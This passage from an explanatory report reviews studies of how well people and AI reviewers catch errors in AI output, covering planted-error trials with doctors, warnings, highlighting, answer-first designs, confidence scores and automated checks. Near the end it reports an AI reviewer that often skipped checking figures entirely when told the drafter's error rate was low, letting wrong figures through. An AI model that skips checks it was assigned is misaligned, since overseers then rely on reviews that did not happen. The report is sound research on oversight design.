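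Merali also had the models do those tasks alone. Their grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the strongest averaged above 6. Yet people averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used. That was higher than the weakest models scored alone (3.3 to 3.7), but well below the strongest.

Participants worked with a chatbot and wrote their own submissions; they never received the AI's finished answer to approve. Someone who asked it only for an outline, or pasted in half of the task, would never have seen the answer that earned a 6. The low grade might therefore reflect how people use chatbots rather than what they do to a good draft, which would make it weaker evidence against human review than it first appears.

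Merali suggests that people stop once the work seems good enough. The payment scheme makes that a little puzzling, since a grade of 5 or more doubled a participant's pay from $15 to $30, and submitting the strongest model's answer unchanged would usually have earned the bonus. Perhaps participants couldn't tell that the model's answer was better than their own, which would be a serious weakness in a reviewer, but Merali did not ask them to compare the two.

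Song, Park and colleagues' *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025) reports a Korean hospital study in which six emergency doctors wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, they edited finished AI drafts for the same cases. Three other doctors rated all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each had been written.

| | Written by hand | Raw AI draft | AI draft after editing |
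|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Editing made the drafts shorter and slightly less complete, as one would expect when doctors cut details they found unnecessary. The fall in correctness is more worrying, but it is only 0.07 points, and the raters agreed least about correctness. Each rater saw the same 50 drafts six times, each time next to a different doctor's work. When Song and colleagues counted only the first time a rater saw each case, the edited notes were still more concise, but the other differences from the raw drafts were no longer significant.

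Average ratings also don't show whether a checkpoint catches specific errors, which is its purpose. One of the 50 drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors deleted this and only the least experienced left it in, so the error appeared in 1 of the 300 edited notes instead of 6. A hospital might accept slightly less complete notes to avoid such errors, especially since editing a note took a median of 32 seconds, against 69.5 for writing one by hand.

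The study isn't a clean test of a checkpoint either. The doctors were adapting drafts to their own style as well as looking for errors, and they had written up the same patients earlier that day, which probably made the false splint easier to notice. A cleaner test would give reviewers drafts of cases they had not seen, some flawed and most sound, and ask them to change only what was wrong. Researchers could then count the errors removed and added instead of comparing average grades.

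### Which errors professionals miss

These experiments used different reviewers and tasks, so their catch rates are not directly comparable. But sorting the results by type of error helps explain some of the differences.

| Type of error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | A splint and dressing that nobody applied | 5 of 6 doctors removed it |
| Invented fact | Fabricated statements in medical information | Junior clinicians found 15.8% |
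| Wrong fact | A misspelt medicine, outdated vaccine advice | At most 7 of 20 doctors corrected each one |
| Wrong inference | A child's diabetic emergency taken for a stomach bug | 5 of 20 doctors flagged it |
| Wrong inference | Planted errors in diagnostic advice | Doctors still reached the right diagnosis in an estimated 62% of flawed cases |

Invented facts have both the best and the worst result in the table. The best comes from six doctors reviewing a single invention, so the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The two tasks also required different knowledge. A doctor who has just written up a patient with no splint can see that a splint in the draft is an error. A fabricated claim about medicine in general may not contradict anything in front of the clinician, who has to already know it is false or look it up. In the chair purchase, an invented supplier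 would resemble the splint, and an invented industry standard would resemble the medical claim.

Wrong inferences are harder to check because every fact behind them may be right. Ashoo separates three steps in checking a medical answer: whether the sources exist and say what the AI claims, whether the AI has interpreted them correctly, and whether its conclusion follows and suits the patient. The first step is quick, but the last may require the doctor to work out the answer independently, which removes much of the reason for using AI. Ashoo notes that there is little direct evidence on how well doctors catch a wrong conclusion when all the citations are accurate.

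Researchers disagree about omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, argues that reviewing a draft can't reveal them even in principle. A lawyer can look up a fabricated citation, but nothing in the draft points to a binding court decision the AI missed, so the lawyer would have to redo the research to find it. *For the record* also suggests omissions may be especially hard for clinicians to spot, for the same reason.

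The doctors in the message simulation did not fit this pattern. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that they caught omissions and objective errors at similar rates, between a quarter and a third of each. The simulation had only four flaws in total, so this is weak evidence that the rates are equal. The result may also depend on where the missing information was. The child's symptoms were in the message that the doctor was answering, so a midpoint reviewer who has that message can find the omission by checking the draft against it. Finding a missed court decision requires a new database search.

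Omissions also seem to be common in real output. Song and colleagues found six among their 50 drafts, compared with one invention. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten doctors gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records and reported missing or confusing information more often than invented facts. The true share of omissions is probably higher, because doctors can't report those they don't notice.

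Song and colleagues found that 58% of the notes the six doctors had written by hand for the same cases left out the same item as the AI. The researchers conclude that these details were not very important. But the doctors may overlook the same things as the AI, which would make them the wrong people to catch its omissions.

We have the least evidence about whether reviewers catch lost or altered qualifiers. In the chart review study, one AI summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, as "severe" when the record listed it as "moderate", a difference that could change the treatment. At least one doctor noticed, but nobody knows how many similar changes went unreported. None of these experiments measured how often professionals caught such changes. The best available figure is still from Takano's résumé reviewer, who restored just over half of the qualifiers.

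### From planted errors to routine work

The planted errors in these experiments were probably much more frequent than the errors of a good system. Half of the cases in the flawed group of the Qazi trial had bad advice, and so did 4 of the 18 patient messages. In the Korean drafts, which contained only natural errors, the audit found 7 in 50. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if AI rarely makes errors. The same people may therefore catch an even smaller share of errors in routine hospital work than they did in these experiments.

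Average accuracy rises as bad advice becomes rarer. Using the estimate of 62% accuracy in cases with bad advice, doctors who received it in one case out of 20 would be right 89.1% of the time, compared with 76.1% in the trial. That calculation assumes they would stay as alert as they were in the trial. Even if they were less alert, sound advice in the other 19 cases would keep the average high, and a hospital that tracked only overall accuracy might not notice that its doctors were accepting nearly every error.

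The catch rate also depends on which errors researchers plant. Qazi and colleagues planted errors that a trained doctor should be able to find, but a real system also makes errors that no reviewer could detect from the material available. Including those would lower the catch rate further. A study with three or four planted errors also provides little evidence about types of error, because one unusually subtle example can change the result for its whole type.

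Doctors in these simulations could approve a bad message without harming a patient. In practice, doctors answer for their decisions, which might make them more careful. But they also have patients waiting, and the simulated inbox held only 18 messages, so a real workload might make them less careful. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

Several of the models are old. The medical experiments used GPT-4o, and the Korean hospital used a small model built on Llama 3, which is far weaker than current systems. This matters more for the editing results than for the Qazi trial, where the researchers wrote the errors themselves and a doctor's response to a plausible wrong diagnosis doesn't necessarily depend on which model produced the rest of the text. Reviewers editing a stronger model's output have fewer errors to remove and more sound text to spoil, so the balance that Song and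 colleagues found in 2025 could be worse for human editors today.

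## Experiments on making reviewers check

If trained doctors let most planted errors through, better-qualified reviewers alone won't fix a weak checkpoint. A company can also change what reviewers see, when they see it and what they have to do before approving. Several of these changes make people accept fewer errors, but many also take time or lead people to reject good advice.

### Warnings and traffic lights

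Qazi and colleagues followed their trial of AI-trained doctors with a test of a remedy, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The 72 doctors in this trial again diagnosed six fictional patients, now with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in three cases for everyone. A randomly chosen group of the doctors also saw a nudge with two parts:

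- An anchor at the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes.
- A traffic light and a number rated the recommendation for the patient in question. Three AI models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each stated their confidence in it, and the rating was the average.

Under the trial's registered plan, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%.

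Doctors who saw the nudge scored an average of 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning across all six cases (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9). If the nudge made no difference in the three sound cases, it added about 15 points in the three flawed ones. In the earlier trial, planting errors in half the cases lowered the average score by 14 points, so the nudge may recover about half of that loss, although the two trials used different doctors and AI models.

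The doctors got the anchor and the light together, so the result can't show which of them helped. The average also doesn't show whether a red or orange light led doctors to reject sound advice.

The light may work less well outside the experiment. The researchers wrote the errors into the advice, and an AI model can probably recognise a mistake that it would not make itself. In ordinary use, the mistakes would be ChatGPT's own, so GPT-5.1 would be rating its own reasoning, and the other two models might miss the same errors.

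The wording of an AI's stated accuracy may also affect how many of its errors people accept. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people classify images of fictitious tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic errors. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they had read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than when they had read that it was right 80% of the time. Earlier experiments cited in the paper found no difference between the two wordings, so the effect is not well established, but changing the wording takes almost no effort.

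In a second experiment, a general warning about AI errors made people less likely to keep repeating the AI's characteristic mistake after its help had ended. In the third, people who had read the warning still made more errors with the AI's help than people who worked without the AI. The task was easy to do by eye, so this AI had little to offer, but the result shows that a warning doesn't cancel the effect of bad advice.

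The effect of reminding reviewers that they are responsible also seems to depend on timing. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) had 96 doctors diagnose ten written cases, see GPT-5.2's diagnosis and then revise their own if it differed.

| What doctors read about responsibility | Final diagnoses that were correct |
|---|---|
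| Nothing | 59% |
| The doctor is fully responsible | 60% |
| Responsibility is shared equally | 50% |
| A reminder appears when the doctor and the AI disagree | 72% |

A blanket statement of full responsibility, which most approval forms contain, made no measurable difference. The reminder shown when the doctor and the AI disagreed did, and it interrupts reviewers only in those cases. Doctors in the last two groups revised their diagnoses about equally often, so those who got the reminder apparently chose better times to revise. But each group had only 24 doctors. Liu and Wu also describe no planted errors in the advice, so the reminder may have helped doctors accept good advice more than reject bad advice. It also can't help when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, because it appears only when they disagree.

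### Highlighting doubtful and missing passages

Highlighting shows reviewers which passages to check, whereas a warning about the whole page leaves them to find the error themselves. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an early test in which MIT and the consulting firm Accenture asked Accenture's business researchers to write two company profiles using text from ChatGPT. One group got plain text. A second group saw possible errors highlighted in orange and, below the text, a list in blue of things the prompt had asked for but the text had left out. A third group saw all of these marks plus purple highlighting on statements that were probably right.

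| | No highlighting | Errors and omissions | Errors, omissions and probably right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first profile | – | not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second profile | – | not significant | 61% |

The group without highlighting also missed more errors than the other two, by 31% in the first profile and 10% in the second. Marking what was probably right slowed people down with no visible benefit, so a gate should mark only doubts and gaps.

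The result for omissions is impressive because reviewers have little else to help them find what is missing. But it depends on having a list of what should be there, and in the experiment the prompt served as that list. A purchasing department could write its own list, including delivery charges, minimum order sizes and warranty terms, but the software would still miss any charge that nobody thought to list.

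People also helped produce the highlighting, so the experiment shows what a good tool could do rather than what an automatic one does. A weak tool could make review worse if reviewers assume that unmarked text is safe. Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of errors unaided but, with the tool, catches 80% of the errors it marks and 10% of those it misses. The tool would then have to mark about 43% of all errors for the reviewer to do as well with it as without it. If it marked 30%, the reviewer would catch 31% of all errors. The researchers left some errors unmarked on purpose, but the article gives no separate figures for them.

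People who used the highlighting were no more likely to say afterwards that they knew what errors to look for. Their final profiles were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text, although they were free to use as little of it as they liked. The highlighting helped them make corrections, but they still relied heavily on ChatGPT's draft.

The content of a mark may matter as much as its position. In *Just Following AI Orders*, clinicians and members of the public decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. When a biased algorithm recommended what to do, they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the algorithm only flagged a feature of the case, they kept their original, unbiased judgement. For the chairs, that favours a mark reading "price list gives a minimum order" over "reject supplier B". But people may also find this kind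 of mark easier to ignore when it is right.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Some designs hold back the AI's answer until the reviewer has done some thinking. The reviewer may have to ask for the advice, wait for it, or record their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, called such designs cognitive forcing functions and found that they can reduce overreliance on AI.

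The strongest recent evidence for having reviewers answer before they see the AI's recommendation comes from *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). Student teachers read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and the reason for it. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and completed the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on students at random, based on the mistaken assumption that the quiet student wasn't engaged. Half of the recommendations were misleading in this way, and a panel of experts had confirmed that they sounded plausible.

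When the advice was misleading, the odds of a fully correct answer were 1.9 times as high for people who had answered before seeing it. If 40% of the advice-first group got such a scenario right, about 56% of the answer-first group would. Everyone reviewed their answers before submitting them, so a second look alone doesn't explain the difference. When the advice was sound, the answer-first group did slightly worse. That difference could be chance, but the margin of error also allows for a real loss. If 70% of the advice-first group got a scenario with sound advice right, the figure for the answer-first group could be between 58% and 72%.

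An earlier experiment with professionals shows where such a loss would come from. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings immediately, and eight had to record their own first. These are the results for the findings on which experts were most likely to agree:

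| | AI shown immediately | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |

Taken at face value, these figures mean that answering first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong about 6% of the time. With so few radiologists, neither difference is precise, but there is a convincing explanation for both. Radiologists who answered first largely ignored the AI, changing their minds on only 5% of the findings where they disagreed with it, so they resisted its errors but also lost most of its help. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Answering first took no extra time, since both groups spent about 190 seconds per image.

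A trial found no overall advantage to doctors answering before or after they saw a language model's analysis. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw its analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI-first group did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. Both groups did better than doctors without AI, who scored 75%.

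Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the AI alone scored close to 90%, so their trial measures how well doctors use good advice. Yan's trial mainly measures how well people resist bad advice. To decide whether reviewers should answer before or after seeing the AI's advice, a purchasing department would need to know how often its own system is wrong. Doctors who answered first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half longer after the researchers excluded people who had not followed the instructions.

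In the trial, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI system, which had instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI was probably adapting to what the doctor had written. A company that wants two independent opinions should record the reviewer's answer where the AI can't read it.

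Forcing people to think doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three designs for doing so failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need the most help. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites a test involving claims invented by language models as evidence that forcing people to think can make automation bias worse.

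### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

An explanation can make an answer easier to check or give reasons to believe it, but only the first is useful at a checkpoint. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. For the chairs, an explanation that shows the row of B's price list beside the £80 lets the reviewer see the minimum order in a few seconds, while a paragraph about B's competitive pricing doesn't make the answer easier to check.

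In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 real proposals submitted to an MIT competition for social projects. Some worked without AI, some saw only its recommendation to pass or reject, and some saw the recommendation with a written explanation. A later version of the paper, quoted in iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that the recommendations improved decisions only when they came without explanations.

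The technology firm Okoone gives more detail in *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. Evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time with either kind of advice, compared with 54% for those who never saw its recommendations. The explanations did the most harm when the AI recommended rejection. Evaluators who read them rejected more proposals that a panel of four experts would have advanced. A company might never discover this kind of error, because an audit of the orders it placed wouldn't cover the suppliers it wrongly turned down.

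The experts' judgement is only an opinion about which young projects deserve support, so some of these "errors" may have been reasonable. But *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In that experiment, neither more nor less persuasive explanations made people meaningfully more accurate than seeing the AI's prediction alone. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive ones slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

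Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied why explanations have mixed effects. Their 200 participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI that the researchers had altered to be right only half the time. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's answer. On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once and from wrong to right 0.6 times, so the advice made their answers less accurate overall.

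The researchers then related these switches to what people said about the AI afterwards. Among people with the same trust in the AI and the same sense of responsibility, those who found its reasoning clear were less likely to make a harmful switch. But people who found the reasoning clear also tended to think the AI more competent and hold it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes went with more harmful switches. The second effect was larger, so overall, people who found the reasoning clear made slightly more harmful switches.

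The experiment doesn't establish this account of how an explanation can both expose errors and hide them, though the account is plausible. The researchers assigned only the explanations at random, and people's attitudes may have resulted from their decisions rather than caused them. The direct link between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was weak, and a correlation of about 0.1 could be chance in a group of 200.

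Explanations can also reveal faults that aren't visible in the recommendation alone. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, people acting as loan officers overrode the AI more often when an explanation showed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. But when their pay depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. Reviewers may therefore not use an optional "show reasoning" button in the cases where it would matter.

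### Planted errors in the live queue

None of these designs measures whether a company's own reviewers are checking. Airport security tests its screeners with threat image projection, in which software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and the screener learns right away whether they caught it. A company could similarly put a recommendation with a known wrong price into the purchasing queue and withdraw it before anyone could place the order.

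TinyFish, an AI company, recommends in its newsletter planting test cases in reviewers' work, with three conditions. The cases must look like real work, or reviewers will learn to recognise them. Employers should track each reviewer's results, because a team's average can hide one person's decline. Testing should be continuous, because people work differently when they know they are being watched. The advice is sensible, but TinyFish cites no trial showing that the practice helps reviewers of AI output catch more real errors.

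Planting errors should make reviewers less likely to overlook flawed cases, because it makes those cases less rare. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations a month are flawed, adding 20 planted errors nearly triples the share of flawed cases. Feedback is less certain to help. In the search experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled, feedback strengthened people's tendency to miss rare targets, probably because most of it confirmed that there was nothing to find. Giving feedback only on planted errors might avoid this, but that too is untested.

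Measuring a reviewer's catch rate with planted errors takes months. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 in one month has a catch rate of 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. After five months and 100 planted errors at the same catch rate, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. One month's low rate is often due to chance, so it is a poor basis for disciplining a reviewer.

### Second reviewers, written reasons and shorter queues

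There is only weak evidence that adding a second reviewer strengthens a checkpoint. Skitka's two-person crews did no better than individuals. Even if two reviewers work independently, the benefit depends on how their disagreements are handled. The table assumes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them flawed, and reviewers who each catch 60% of flaws and wrongly reject 10% of sound recommendations.

| Rule | Flawed recommendations stopped, out of 50 | Sound ones rejected, out of 950 |
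|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30 | 95 |
| Either of two reviewers can reject | 42 | 181 |
| Both reviewers have to reject | 18 | 10 |

Letting either reviewer reject a recommendation stops 12 more flawed ones, but it adds about 86 false alarms and doubles the reviewing time. Requiring both to reject stops fewer flawed recommendations than a single reviewer would. A company could instead send disagreements to a third person who checks the sources, but under these assumptions that person would have to examine 195 cases.

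The second reviewer can also easily lose their independence. TinyFish describes a study in which 350 people labelled data with AI suggestions. The suggestions moved people's labels towards the AI's and made people more confident, but didn't make them faster. Two reviewers who read the AI's page before deciding may agree because the AI persuaded them both.

Asking for written reasons has a different weakness, because reviewers can copy the AI's. Many gates let reviewers approve with one click but ask them to explain a rejection. Beck and colleagues found that people rejected fewer figures when they had to type a correction for each rejection. Matschak and colleagues suggest making people justify a change of mind in the AI's favour instead, though they did not test this. In Yan's study, student teachers all had to choose a reason, and those who saw misleading advice first were more likely to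 copy its reason along with its plan. Reviewers would probably fill a "reason for approval" box with the AI's own arguments. An answer that isn't on the AI's page, such as the price for 2,000 chairs and where it appears in the price list, would be harder to fake.

Reviewers should sometimes say they can't tell, but AI advice discourages this. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgement about 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy made them override the AI more often and get more answers right, but raised the rate of withheld judgement with AI advice only to 7%. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment made no difference, perhaps because it went only to the top 10% and seemed unattainable.

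The case for shorter queues rests on observations of medical alerts. TinyFish cites a study of 112 primary-care clinicians in which each additional alert during a patient's visit was associated with 30% lower odds that the clinician would accept it. If clinicians accept 50% of alerts that appear alone, they would accept 33% when there are three and 19% when there are five. At another hospital, a new records system increased interruptive drug alerts sixfold, and acceptance of the most severe ones fell from 100% to 8.4%. Neither study assigned the number of alerts at random, and a patient with five alerts may have more trivial ones. Still, reviewers probably give each recommendation less attention when they have to check every one. These figures don't show how many recommendations a person can review in an hour before they miss more errors, so any limit is a guess.

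### A gate for the supplier recommendation

The company can combine these pieces into a gate for the 2,000 chairs. The table lists the steps in the order the reviewer or the company would meet them.

| Step | Evidence | Untested part |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer reads B's price list and enters the price for 2,000 chairs before seeing the AI's figure | Answering first reduced acceptance of wrong advice for student teachers, and probably for radiologists | Whether it works for one fact instead of a whole judgement |
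| Software marks any mismatch and any term missing from a standard list | Highlighting tripled the detection of omissions at Accenture | Fully automatic marking |
| Each price in the recommendation appears beside its source, and the persuasive prose comes last or not at all | Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking easy; prose explanations did not improve decisions | This layout, and any use in purchasing |
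| The screen gives the system's audited error rate, and a reminder of responsibility appears if the reviewer and the AI disagree | Small trials with doctors and laboratory experiments | Whether people still notice after months of use |
| The reviewer can approve, reject or say "can't tell" | People rarely withhold judgement when they have AI advice | Whether the button helps |
| A second person checks expensive orders without seeing the first person's verdict | Only calculations that assume independence | Any benefit with AI recommendations |
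| Planted errors go through the queue all year | Established practice in airport screening | Any effect on the catch rate for AI output |

The first step would probably expose the £80 error, because the reviewer would enter £95 and the software would show that the two prices differ. But a reviewer who misread the price list the same way the AI did would also enter £80, and the software would show no difference. The second step would reveal the missing delivery charge if delivery was on the list. The comparison would still need a final review after both steps.

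Asking reviewers for a price instead of a ranking is meant to avoid the problem that Fogliato and colleagues found. Reviewers who have already chosen supplier A may defend that choice, but they have little reason to defend a number they copied from a price list, and they can look it up again. The check is also cheap. If the ranking depends on ten prices and each takes a minute to find, the check costs £10 at £60 an hour, and it pays for itself if it prevents one £10,000 mistake in 1,000 orders.

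The largest untested part is how these steps work in combination. A reviewer given a form, highlighted passages, a reminder and a request for page numbers on every order may start clicking through all of them, as the clinicians did with their alerts. The company could start with the price entry and the planted errors, which would show whether the catch rate improves, then try the other steps one at a time and keep each only if it raises that rate further.

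## Tests of confidence scores and automatic checks

Software could limit the extra checks on prices and terms to the orders that need them, but only if it could flag confidently worded recommendations that are wrong without also flagging most of the correct ones.

### How much a person still has to read

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much of an AI's output a person still has to inspect. The test used six tasks from regulated financial firms, such as extracting the terms of a fund, screening names against a list and summarising a long filing. Four language models did each task in three setups, and each of the 72 configurations ran three times.

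- In the plain setup, the model simply did the task.
- In the citing setup, it also had to quote a source passage for each item, state its confidence, and decline to answer if the document gave no support.
- In the self-checking setup, it then reread its own output against the source and made corrections.

The review burden is the share of items a person must inspect to keep the remaining errors at or below 1% of all items. The reviewer starts with the items with the lowest confidence scores and stops at a cutoff.

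How a company chooses that cutoff affects the result. Suppose it has 400 past items with known answers, and nearly all the errors among them have a stated confidence below 92%. A cutoff of 92% works very well on those 400, partly by luck, because the company chose it to fit them. Among next month's items, more errors will probably have a stated confidence above the cutoff. Ahuja therefore set each cutoff on half of the cases and measured the result on the other half, a method called out-of-sample testing.

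| | Plain | Citing | Self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items correct before review | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Review burden on new cases | 100% | 49% | 44% |
| Configurations that stayed within the 1% limit | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Average response time | 9.7 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 22.1 seconds |

The plain setup doesn't state confidence, so reviewers have no reason to read one item before another and must read them all. Asking for citations and confidence roughly halved the reading, even though the output was slightly less accurate.

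The citing setup broke the error limit in three cases, only one configuration different from self-checking, although Ahuja calls self-checking the only setup that fails to hold the limit. A better reason to doubt the 44% burden for self-checking is that it falls below the 47% Ahuja calculated with hindsight. That calculation used the best cutoff for errors already known, so it should give the lowest achievable burden. The tested cutoffs probably came in lower because some of them let too many errors through. If so, the saving over the citing setup isn't real.

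The calculation also assumes perfect reviewers. In the plain setup, 3.8% of items were wrong, so full review can meet a 1% limit only if reviewers correct at least about three-quarters of the errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would leave about 1.5% of items wrong under full review. With the citing setup, the same reviewer would leave about 2.7% wrong, because up to 1% go unread and the reviewer misses another 1.7%.

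A trial run would not have revealed most of these problems. Of the 72 configurations, 57 got everything right at least once on a single case, which is roughly what a vendor's demonstration shows. Only 32 met Ahuja's stricter standard, which required 99% accuracy across all runs, identical answers to identical inputs, no invented quotations and informative confidence scores. Of the 25 that passed only the first test, 15 had confidence scores that were not informative enough, and all 15 also had some other fault.

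### Ranking right claims above wrong ones

Ahuja used the area under the curve to judge whether confidence is informative. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right item has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a summary of the suppliers' contracts contains four right claims, stated at 95%, 90%, 90% and 80%, and two wrong ones, at 90% and 70%. That makes eight pairs of a right claim and a wrong one. The right claim has the higher confidence in five pairs, the same in two and a lower one in the last, so the area is 6/8, or 0.75. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

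This measure differs from calibration. A system that gives every claim 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its area under the ROC curve is 0.5 because correct and incorrect claims get the same score. The routing rule based on calibrated confidence would send either all or none of its claims to a person.

The citing setup averaged 0.63 and the self-checking setup 0.65, both below the 0.70 that Ahuja considers the minimum for production use. For summaries of real filings, the average was 0.52, which means confidence scores were almost no help in identifying the wrong claims. Of the six tasks, summarising is probably the closest to writing a recommendation. In the citing setup, 5.9% of the summary claims were wrong. If confidence scores can't help a reviewer choose which claims to read, the reviewer has to read about 83 of every 100 to leave only one wrong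 claim unread.

Ahuja counted a summary claim as wrong only if its quoted passage did not appear in the filing, so a claim that misinterpreted a genuine quotation counted as right. Confidence scores might predict misinterpretations better than missing quotations, but Ahuja did not test this.

The scores were much better on simpler work. Every model in every setup extracted fund terms perfectly, but the documents were clean and computer-generated. The lowest score was about 80%, for reconciling an account balance with a list of transactions. After testing the system on its own, messier documents, a company could reasonably have reviewers spend less effort on extracted fields than on totals and summaries.

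### A hundred planted errors

A second model can look for errors, whatever the first one's confidence score. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten openly available psychology papers, ten in each. Some were altered statements and others were deletions, such as a missing sentence on how the authors calculated their main measure. Litvak added the deletions because the first set of errors was too easy for the models.

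Of the eleven systems, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning found the most errors, 71, and a commercial tool called Reviewer3 found the fewest, 30. The general-purpose models together found 91, and adding the two commercial tools raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times found no more errors, so the gain came from using different systems. Litvak also cites University of Chicago work in which the best setup found 71.6% of planted errors in papers from eight subject areas.

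All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, in one paper Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of their advance plan for the study. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked.

If the eleven systems had missed errors independently, all eleven would have missed far less than one error in 100. They all missed seven in 100, so adding more models of the same kind would probably not help much with those errors. The delivery charge that nobody extracted in the chair purchase is an error of this type. A standard list of required items might have exposed the deleted statements, but Litvak did not test one.

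The benchmark also didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and roughly 440 of them matched no planted error. Some of those will be real problems in the original papers and some will be mistakes, but nobody has checked which. The eleven systems together made 3,641 comments, or 364 per paper before removing duplicates. Using all eleven instead of GPT-5.5 alone raises the number of errors found from 71 to 93, but leaves someone with about seven times as many comments to sort.

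Litvak used an AI judge to determine whether each comment matched a planted error, and only spot-checked the results. The models date from the first half of 2026, so current ones may find more errors, though not necessarily the omissions.

### An AI reviewer that decides not to look

Even a capable AI reviewer can fail because it doesn't check. This happened in the experiment with financial briefs, when the reviewer was told the error rate was 3% but it was actually 30%. Lijo also recorded every line of the company filings that the reviewer opened, and this record shows how the failure happened.

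Nine lookups covered every figure in a brief. The instructions said that each lookup took 3 minutes and a missed error wasted 10 hours, so checking everything took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs contained an error. The AI reviewer appears to have made this calculation and then checked either everything or nothing. In a separate test with accurate error rates, it opened either no lines or all nine in 96% of reviews. At a 2% error rate, it checked nothing in three quarters of reviews, and at 10% or above it checked everything in every review.

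A partial check would have helped. When Lijo limited the reviewer to one lookup, it caught 32% of the planted errors, and with three it caught 48%. The reviewer chose where to look better than chance, since a single random lookup would have found the incorrect figure about 15% of the time.

Across the three versions of the test, all 16 wrong figures that survived came from reviews in which the reviewer never opened the relevant line. In all 20 reviews where the reviewer opened a line that exposed the error, the reviewer corrected it. The instructions warned against trusting track records in 40 reviews. In 26 of those, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified but checked nothing.

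A company could act on this by keeping the drafting system's track record out of the AI reviewer's instructions. When Lijo's reviewer had no information about the drafter, it checked every line of all 20 drafts and wrongly changed none of them. The company could also have the software require a lookup of each price that affects the ranking, and send the recommendation to a person if the record shows no lookup. The record is better evidence of checking for this AI than it would be for a person, who can open a price list without taking it in.

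### Checks at each hand-off

Ordinary code can do some checks without a reviewer. *SCIENTIST CREW* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a system of 30 AI agents that turns research results into a paper. Each agent passes a structured file to the next, and code checks the file before work continues. The code recalculates each number from the raw results and looks for each quotation in the source. If a check fails, the file goes back to the agent that wrote it, with the reason. AI auditors handle questions that require reading, such as whether a cited paper supports a sentence.

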